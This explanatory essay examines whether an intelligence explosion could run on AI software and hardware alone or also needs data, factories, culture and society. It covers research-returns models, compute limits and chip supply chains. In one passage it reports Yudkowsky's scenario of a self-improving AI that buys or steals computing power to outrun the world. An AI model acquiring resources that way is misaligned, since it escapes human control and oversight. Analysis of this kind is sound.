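# Does an intelligence explosion need only better hardware and software, or also knowledge, culture and society?

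## What an intelligence explosion is and what could feed it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that capability rises faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades, it was discussed mostly by philosophers and a few computer scientists, but it is now a practical matter for the companies that build AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems write most of the code inside those companies, and ask whether this could accelerate progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

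People who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about what would drive it. On the narrow view, progress in AI software is enough, with or without better chips. On the broad view, capability growth also depends on the wider economy, on accumulated knowledge and culture, or on social organisation, and a feedback loop inside one laboratory would stall or slow down without them. If the narrow view is right, one company could pull far ahead of everyone else using only its own data centres, and outsiders might learn of it late. On the broad view, the explosion would depend on those outsiders too.

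### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case in a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself.
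4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
5. Each round brings a large enough gain, quickly enough, that progress speeds up and does not peter out.
6. Intelligence therefore explodes, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the fourth step is only implicit in Good's words. Most critics attack the fifth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad observes that growth can be fast and still fall well short of an explosion. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, for example, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. An explosion in the usual sense needs growth that keeps speeding up while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect that.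 Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defends the possibility of an explosion but also treats the fifth step as the key issue. Yudkowsky calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better at thinking a system becomes when it spends its thinking on improving itself.

Going from step 3 to step 4 requires another assumption, that designing a better machine is enough to get one. Somebody also has to make the chips, find the electricity, train the system and check whether it works. An ultraintelligent machine could presumably plan all of this better than people do, but the factories would still have to be built, and some facts can't be discovered by thinking alone. The argument works only if design is the one activity that limits progress, or if the other activities speed up along with it. Good relies on the same assumption in his next sentence,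 which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. He describes the machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had given a fuller account. Engineers begin with a machine whose latent intelligence matches a small lizard's, then build a far more expensive one at the level of a human baby, and then, for slightly more money, a baby Newton. The intelligence is only latent because the machine knows nothing yet. People must train it much as they train a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talking to it. They then "educate it and teach it its own construction", and only after that do they ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected an explosive development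 in science to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date. His famous 1965 paragraph omits this education, and much of the later dispute is about whether an intelligence explosion requires it.

### What goes into an AI system's ability

An AI model today is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, often over months, until the model predicts text well or succeeds at the tasks its developers set. Its abilities depend on several inputs.

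Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI systems, which depends on how many chips a company has and how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates training compute, which is used to make a model, from inference compute, which is used to run it. A company that wants to use its models as researchers needs a lot of inference compute, and additional compute for the experiments they run.

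Algorithms are the methods used, including the layout of the network, the training procedure and the code that keeps the chips in use. With a better algorithm, a model can reach the same ability with less compute, or greater ability with the same amount.

Training data is the material a model learns from. For a long time this was mainly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and programming, developers now also rely on synthetic data, which AI systems write, and on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can score quickly. The model attempts these tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

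All of these depend on people, tools and institutions. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. Schools, journals and online forums produced the writing that models learn from. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in August 2026, humans at the AI companies still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

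Researchers who study intelligence explosions usually sort this list into hardware and software. Chan and colleagues count data as software, along with algorithms, code and the way a company runs its research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also puts synthetic data under software. This makes sense if the concern is speed, because a company can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and build facilities for. But it groups algorithms with data, which can have different origins. A laboratory can invent a training algorithm in-house, but whether it can make good data in-house depends on the subject. A computer can test a program in seconds, while testing an answer in biology may require slow, noisy and expensive experiments. Much of the disagreement between the narrow and broad views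 is about whether data belongs with software.

Once an AI system helps to produce any of these inputs, a loop forms. In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI does work that makes the next generation better. Ord suggests that AI could design better chips for existing factories, make the training of the next model cheaper or more effective, fine-tune its own parameters, or rewrite its "harness", the software that connects a model to tools. He uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. Axios reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached it.

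### Take-off speed

Take-off speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. The research group AI Impacts cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, in which a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Bostrom's scale concerns the ability of AI, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. He calls a take-off slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even this "slow" take-off would be an unprecedented boom.

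AI capability and economic output can grow at different speeds. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows gradually but starts out tiny beside the rest of the economy. The sector barely affects world output until AI is close to transforming everything, and then output leaps without a leap in the technology. AI could also improve explosively inside a few laboratories while output lags, because companies are still redesigning their workflows and workers are still deciding when to trust it.

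Whether a take-off happens in one AI system or across society is a separate question from how fast it goes. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketches, the first AI system to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and outruns the rest of the world. He contrasts this with a view that he attributes, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. On that view, any single AI is small compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so AI progress continues to come mostly from the world's combined contributions to AI research, and the growth spreads across society. That growth could still be fast, since Hanson predicted that the world economy would reach a doubling time of between a month and a year.

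### Three questions in one

The question of whether an intelligence explosion needs only better hardware and software has three parts. Can narrow technical progress start the loop? Can it keep the loop going? And would the resulting systems be broadly capable, or capable only in narrow technical areas?

The answer to the first question now seems to be yes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. But a loop can run for years and add only a little to what people were achieving anyway.

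On the second question, Yudkowsky offers a useful comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. It would die away if *k* was below one and grow if *k* was above one. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That figure includes the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when fission products break down further. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, *k* was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

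Yudkowsky's reactor illustrates what the two sides disagree about, though it isn't evidence about AI and he doesn't offer it as such. A feedback loop that needs slow inputs from outside to keep going runs at the pace of those inputs. On the broad view, AI research is a loop of this kind. The narrow view is right only if AI research can sustain itself on the fast inputs alone. In the software-only version of that view, AI progress accelerates even if compute and the number of human researchers don't grow.

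A working loop produces acceleration only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as Davidson and colleagues explain. Researchers express this condition through the returns to research, *r*. Human population growth met the condition for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Population also shows that such a trend may not continue. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

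A person can say yes to the first question and no to the third, as Tom Reed does in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed accepts that AI may fully automate AI research but denies that this would soon produce superintelligence in every field. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the available text is commentary on the work rather than a record of it. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. A model can learn from plenty of online strategy advice, but learning to write convincing advice is different from learning to win.

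The Dominion example is weaker than Reed's argument, because a laboratory could program the game's rules and let a model play itself millions of times. Reed's position rests on cases such as running a large company or winning an election, where no such simulator exists and the results depend on what other people want and will do. Chan and colleagues, who worry far more about an explosion than Reed does, also accept that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics long before it does so generally.

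The existing mathematical models do not help much here. Ord points out that many of them track the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply, and so describe a "labour explosion". Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Even so, a model of growth in the number of AI researchers cannot show what else those researchers would be good at.

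### The narrow view and three forms of the broad view

Yudkowsky has long held the narrow view. He argues that people could never use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI can use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. Davidson and colleagues are more cautious, giving about even odds that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress.

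In the economic form of the broad view, AI capability can grow only as fast as the wider economy supplies what it needs. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil rejects the idea of a software-only explosion because he expects shortages of real-world data and compute for experiments.

According to the cultural form, intelligence lies mostly in knowledge accumulated over generations, and much less in the individual brain or program. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued along these lines, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names him among the critics of recursive improvement.

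The social view is that leaps in intelligence come from new ways of organising many minds. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

The social form is the hardest of the three to distinguish from the narrow view, because a company that runs a million copies of a model already has a kind of society inside its data centres. Evans and colleagues think people will remain part of the mix, but their general point about organisation does not depend on that. Good noticed the overlap in 1962, writing that if the machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or ...".

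## How AI research could speed itself up through software alone

The software-only version of the narrow view depends on how much AI systems gain when they work on improving AI. In 2013, Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In the first, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", returns are poor because most interesting computing problems demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gets back only about log(*w*). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and after a few rounds the result barely increases. People might still build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries of his day are gone, and millions of such machines would get only a little further than one. In the other two possibilities, middling returns let AI add to growth much as earlier technologies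 did, while high returns lead to explosive progress.

Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, a comparison he admits is badly oversimplified. He also expects an AI to look for ways around whatever slows it down. A company or an AI that runs short of one input will try to manage with less of it, whereas the uranium in a reactor does not push a control rod back out. These arguments make fast growth conceivable, but Yudkowsky has no figure for the returns and presents their size as an open problem.

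### Replacing the researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use data to study the problem in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every research task that a remote employee of a leading AI company could do, but the stock of chips stopped growing.

A company in that position would have a huge workforce compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Forethought estimated the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025, each producing about ten words per second, and expected many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computing power could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers,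 if expert-level AI needed no more of it to run than today's systems.

However, the first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to produce what an expert thinks of in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the computation needed to fall soon afterwards as the software improves.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in thinking to speed up software progress by much less than 900-fold, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and share the same chips for their experiments. In their formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds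 up progress 2.8-fold and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a combined speedup of about 15-fold. They use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker systems would already have found the easier improvements.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Progress may or may not keep accelerating after that first jump, as Forethought illustrates with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and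 a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling is quicker still.

To derive the general condition, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research effort to date. Suppose *A* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*, where *r* is the returns to research. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so the effort added each month is proportional to *A*.

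1. To double *A*, total effort *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling needs *R* to grow by the same factor again, from a higher base. So it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the doubling before.
3. By then *A* has doubled, so the AI workforce does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

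If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if *r* is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | New research needed, compared with the doubling before | Time needed, compared with the doubling before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 1.4 months | 25 months |
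| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 58 months | 214 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes roughly two years at *r* = 1.2 and almost eighteen at *r* = 0.7. If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about 37 months, which nobody takes literally. Progress that eventually fizzles out could still be dramatic for a while. In one case Forethought considers, *r* is 0.7 but full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress becomes very slow.

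These figures assume that doubling the workforce doubles the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden think the gain is much smaller, for the same reasons that 900 times the thinking speeds up research only about 8 times. They add a number *p*, which is how many times the pace doubles when the workforce doubles, and put it at about 0.3. The time ratio becomes 2^(*p*(1−*r*)/*r*). The border between acceleration and fizzle stays at *r* = 1, but near it the pace rises or falls more gradually. With a first doubling of four months and *p* at 0.3, ten doublings take about 34 months at *r* = 1.2 and 62 months at *r* = 0.7.

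### Estimating *r* from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI research is fully automated, because people have been doing it for decades. They usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

The best data come from computer vision. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell between 2012 and 2022, and counted the authors who published on both vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It also estimated *r* at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. More recently, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate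 that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort, and academic vision research from the 2010s is only a rough guide to what would happen in an automated laboratory. Davidson and Houlden therefore start from 1.4 and adjust it five times.

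| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: efficiency of training vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

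Davidson and Houlden give *r* a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Only their starting point is a direct measurement of *r*. The adjustments are judgements, some supported by a little data, and they first triple the estimate and then cut it by more than two thirds. Small changes to them can therefore move the result across the threshold of 1. For example, the first adjustment doubles *r*. Davidson and Houlden base that factor on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. They say they trust the experiments more. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, their median would have been almost exactly 1.

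Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in a way that makes this closeness easier to see. They use elasticities: the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one percent. Better algorithms affect the search for new ones through two channels. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make the AI systems that do the searching more capable. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. Davidson and Houlden's median values give 0.75 for the first channel and 0.30 for the second, a total of 1.05. (With people still doing part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues put the present loop below the threshold, though strengthening.)

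So the data are compatible with an explosion but do not show that one would happen. Ord warns that behaviour near the border is extremely sensitive to small differences, while all the measurements are rough and noisy. Forethought's estimate reflects this uncertainty, with Eth and Davidson putting the chance of a software explosion between 30% and 60% if hardware stopped growing at full automation and society did not intervene.

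### How much progress would fit into a year

Even a real explosion would eventually end, since no software could make a pocket calculator perform as well as an expert. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software cannot improve further. With their median values, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow once training is a few factors of ten more efficient.

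Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away the limit is by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. Human learning is also far from perfect, because people live too briefly to learn all they could, spend little of their time on any one subject, and have to coordinate through slow speech. Taking all this into account, they estimate that the limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. This is the shakiest part of their work, as they acknowledge. The largest past gain in training efficiency they could find was a hundredfold over three years.

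They ran the model many times with different values for these unknowns. They estimate about a 60% chance that software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year" of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace. Since they attribute half of that pace to growing compute, three such years require six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from the first ChatGPT. They don't expect thirty years of progress in a single year unless AI research finds an entirely new paradigm.

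This forecast is much milder than that of Yudkowsky, who thought an explosion might last years or months, but also days or even seconds. The objection that the narrow view implies superintelligence within days doesn't apply to the version its most careful defenders hold.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they won approval for less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to keep adding money and labour. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder,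 whoever works on them.

Defenders of the narrow view agree that ideas get harder to find, but the returns to research, *r*, already take this into account. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78% more research than the one before. An explosion only requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty. Research productivity can fall even when *r* is high, as Thorstad's example of chips shows. Each improvement in chips took more research than the last, but every doubling of total research spending still bought several doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that *r* was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though both numbers may be too high.

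Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long high returns can last. An explosion needs many rounds of improvement, and even a slow decline in returns adds up over them. Davidson and Houlden include such a decline, but its speed depends on their guess about how far software can improve. Ord thinks measurements over a limited stretch can never settle the question, because returns that look explosive now may weaken later, and weak ones may recover.

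Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Ord replies that the chess result depends on the scale used. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so if a player's Elo rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much better a machine has become at research.

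Davidson and Houlden avoid that problem by measuring software progress in units of research labour. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This is the right unit for a model of the loop, but it still requires a judgement about how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. The competing figures of 1.7 and 2.5 reflect different judgements about this.

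Thorstad's final point is that bottlenecks limit the overall speedup. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole process gets at most ten times as fast. Full automation would remove this problem for research tasks, since none would be left for people. It is unclear whether AI will get that far, and Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks will resist automation. Even with full automation, running experiments and training new models would still be slow, because that time isn't spent on human work.

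### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which requires chips. All the estimates of *r* come from a period when computing power grew enormously. Perhaps much of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, and the growing number of researchers mattered less than the method assumes. In that case, a million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

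Forethought replies that more efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and choose experiments more carefully. They could also work on things that need little compute, such as better prompting and better tools. Even so, Eth and Davidson think limited compute is a serious enough problem to lower their best guess for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that includes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

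Whether AI research could speed itself up through software alone depends heavily on how large an experiment has to be to be informative. If small experiments are enough, more efficient software lets researchers run more of them on the same chips, so fixed hardware is not much of a constraint. If researchers need runs close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms won't increase the number of runs, because each one will take up the same share of the chips as before. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to. Davidson and Houlden point out that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't risen in recent years, since the largest training runs grew along with the supply of chips. Software still improved quickly, which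 counts in favour of the narrow view.

The mathematics depends on how far more thinking can make up for too few experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1 and call this an important assumption. At 1, extra thinking always helps. With compute fixed, each hundredfold increase in thinking makes the research input ten times as large. At any value below 1, the number of experiments puts a ceiling on the research input. Near that ceiling, more thinking adds almost nothing, and the loop can continue only as fast as experiments that need less compute raise the ceiling.

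Researchers interviewed for the forecasting project AI 2027 thought that with a tenth of the compute they would progress about 40% more slowly, which suggests that compute matters less than one might fear. But they had far more compute per person than a workforce of a million AIs would have. The strongest objection to the software-only argument is that a shortage of compute would slow progress, and only the AI companies have the data to answer it.

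### Time to train new models

Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table's example with *r* = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about six weeks, so by then the software would be improving faster than a company could train new models from scratch to use the improvements.

Forethought answers that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut the length of a run to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each run takes nine tenths as long, they fit into twenty months. When Davidson and Houlden added a version of this trade-off to their simulations, requiring the length of training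 to halve whenever software progress doubled in speed, the results barely changed. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, and doubts that it can keep shrinking indefinitely. He shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum, such growth is impossible, however much each generation improves on the last. A loop can take only seconds when an AI rewrites the tools around itself, but these tools are only a small part of what makes a model better, and Ord expects the gains to run out soon unless the model itself improves.

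He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation time reached its minimum, and level off later. This rules out the steepest curves on the charts but does little to rule out the forecast of three years' progress in one, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years' progress every year.

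### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements in AI help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and 4 times as efficient after the company has scaled up its training runs. Crediting the full factor of 4 to the algorithm would attribute some of the effect of compute growth to software. In a software-only explosion compute wouldn't grow, so the gain would stay close to 1.1 and the true *r* would be lower than the estimate.

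Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. Suppose a company trains its 2025 model with 10 units of compute and its 2026 model with 30, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 100 units to match the 2026 model. The new algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. For a fair comparison, the company should use them to train a model on the old budget of 10 units. If the 2025 algorithms would need 25 units to match that model, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient.

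These numbers are also made up, but they show that the correction may not be trivial. Growth rates work on a logarithmic scale, where 2.5 is about a quarter less than 3.3. Reducing an *r* of 1.2 by a quarter would bring it down to 0.9. Davidson argues that the effect is small because he thinks companies compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He is guessing about what happens inside the companies, and he asks them to publish the data.

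Subtracting this effect from Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would be wrong, because they had already cut *r* from 3 to 1.7 for much the same reason. That cut may have been too large if the distortion is as small as Davidson now thinks, although it applied to academic vision research and not to the companies' own measurements.

### What the model holds fixed or leaves out

Davidson and Houlden hold total compute constant, including what is used for experiments. This makes their forecast cautious in one respect, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, make it safe or check whether it is legal.

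The paper's equations count training data as software and have no separate term for it. The paper assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. It concedes that this may be too generous, because companies may have to spend a lot of compute on producing good data, which they did not need to do in the past. The equations also do not describe how AI would make its discoveries, whether by designing algorithms, writing synthetic data or in some other way.

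The equations represent ability as a single number, which measures how good AI is at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow ability from the broader abilities that matter to the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce a system that excels in fields where no computer can grade the answers. The equations also omit chip factories, what AI systems could learn from people and institutions outside the laboratory, and the rest of the economy.

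## Why better hardware draws in factories, suppliers and the wider economy

AI systems could improve hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought's Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two hardware feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI to work on the next design. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories, and the new chips run the AI that directs further building.

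Better hardware could keep a software loop going if the loop's own returns fall slightly short of what it needs. Past returns to research have been much higher for chips than for software. However, a better chip design is useless until a factory has made the chips, which takes months, and building another factory takes years. The loop would also depend on other companies, because AI developers generally buy their chips or pay another company to make them.

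### One chip, from design to data centre

The designers of a processor like those Nvidia sells for training AI decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in a specialised programming language, and use software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence to arrange billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Designing a top chip takes a large team two to three years or more and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026), which explains the investment firm's stake in a chip-design startup. Much of the effort goes into checking the design, because nobody can patch a faulty circuit once it has been etched into silicon.

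Chip design suits AI well because a computer can simulate and score a circuit before anyone builds it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chip company AMD. Synopsys is preparing seven specialised AI agents for chip development, due for general release by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Ricursive Intelligence, the startup in Lightspeed's article, hopes to cut design time from years to weeks. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, worked on AI for chip design at Google and want to build the chip-technology loop. By January 2026 investors valued the company at $4 billion, though it had fewer than ten employees. Critics say that self-improving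 AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks (Peddie, *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*).

The finished design goes to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the chip in layers on a disc of silicon, repeatedly depositing material, printing a pattern with light and etching away the excess. These steps have to happen in order, so a disc typically spends several months in the factory, however many engineers work on the design. The finest patterns require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML developed these machines, and Fortune (2024) reports that nobody can make today's leading chips without them. Intel's chief executive had to negotiate with ASML to be first to receive its latest model. ASML depends on two German firms, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. Other companies supply the silicon discs, the light-sensitive chemicals, and the machines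 that deposit, etch and inspect each layer.

The processor also needs very fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A packaging plant joins the two with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Other firms build the servers, network equipment and cooling, and the data centre needs land, permits, transformers and a power supply. It takes a good part of the world's precision industry to produce what the narrow view lists as a single input, "better hardware".

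Faster chip design would help a lot at first and much less later. Suppose design takes thirty months, and manufacture, packaging and testing take six. If AI cut design to one month, a new chip would arrive after seven months instead of thirty-six, about five times as fast. Making the AI designers ten times faster again would save less than another month. Some chip improvements also need new machines or materials, which somebody has to build and test before any design can use them.

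Expanding production is slower still. A leading-edge factory costs ten billion dollars or more and usually takes several years to build, equip and bring up to full output. Its suppliers, such as the lithography machine maker ASML, have to expand too, or the factory won't have enough equipment to fill it. Robots could shorten much of this work, but copying factories only keeps production growing at a constant rate. If one set of factories and robots can produce a second set in two years, the stock doubles every two years for as long as materials and energy last. For growth to speed up, each new set has to be better than the last or quicker to build, so the production loop also needs a source of better technology.

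A shortage of compute would at least attract investment in new chip factories, because it would raise prices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could make compute more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. Until the new factories open, though, a laboratory that wants more chips for research has to outbid everyone who wants them for something else.

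### Intel, the self-improving company

For decades, companies have used computer chips to design better ones. *When Machines Improve Machines*, by Vinding, quotes at length a 2010 passage in which the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam offers Intel as an example of a "superintelligence" that already improves itself. Intel's engineers design microprocessors on computers, and faster microprocessors let them run more sophisticated simulations and use software for more of the work that hundreds of people used to do. Each new generation of chips then helps design the next. Naam calls the company a superintelligence because its people and machines together can do what no single person could. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, and so did Google's.

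In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam and the science writer George Dvorsky debate whether AI would behave differently. Naam thinks it wouldn't, partly because many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for roughly linear progress, an argument close to Thorstad's. Dvorsky replies that an intelligence explosion only has to reach a very high level fairly quickly and doesn't need to approach infinity.

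A company's growth is a poor measure of how well its technology improves itself. Intel's sales depend on demand for computers and on its competitors. Its chips improved exponentially for more than forty years. It is puzzling that this exponential rate held steady even though each generation of chips gave engineers better tools for designing the next.

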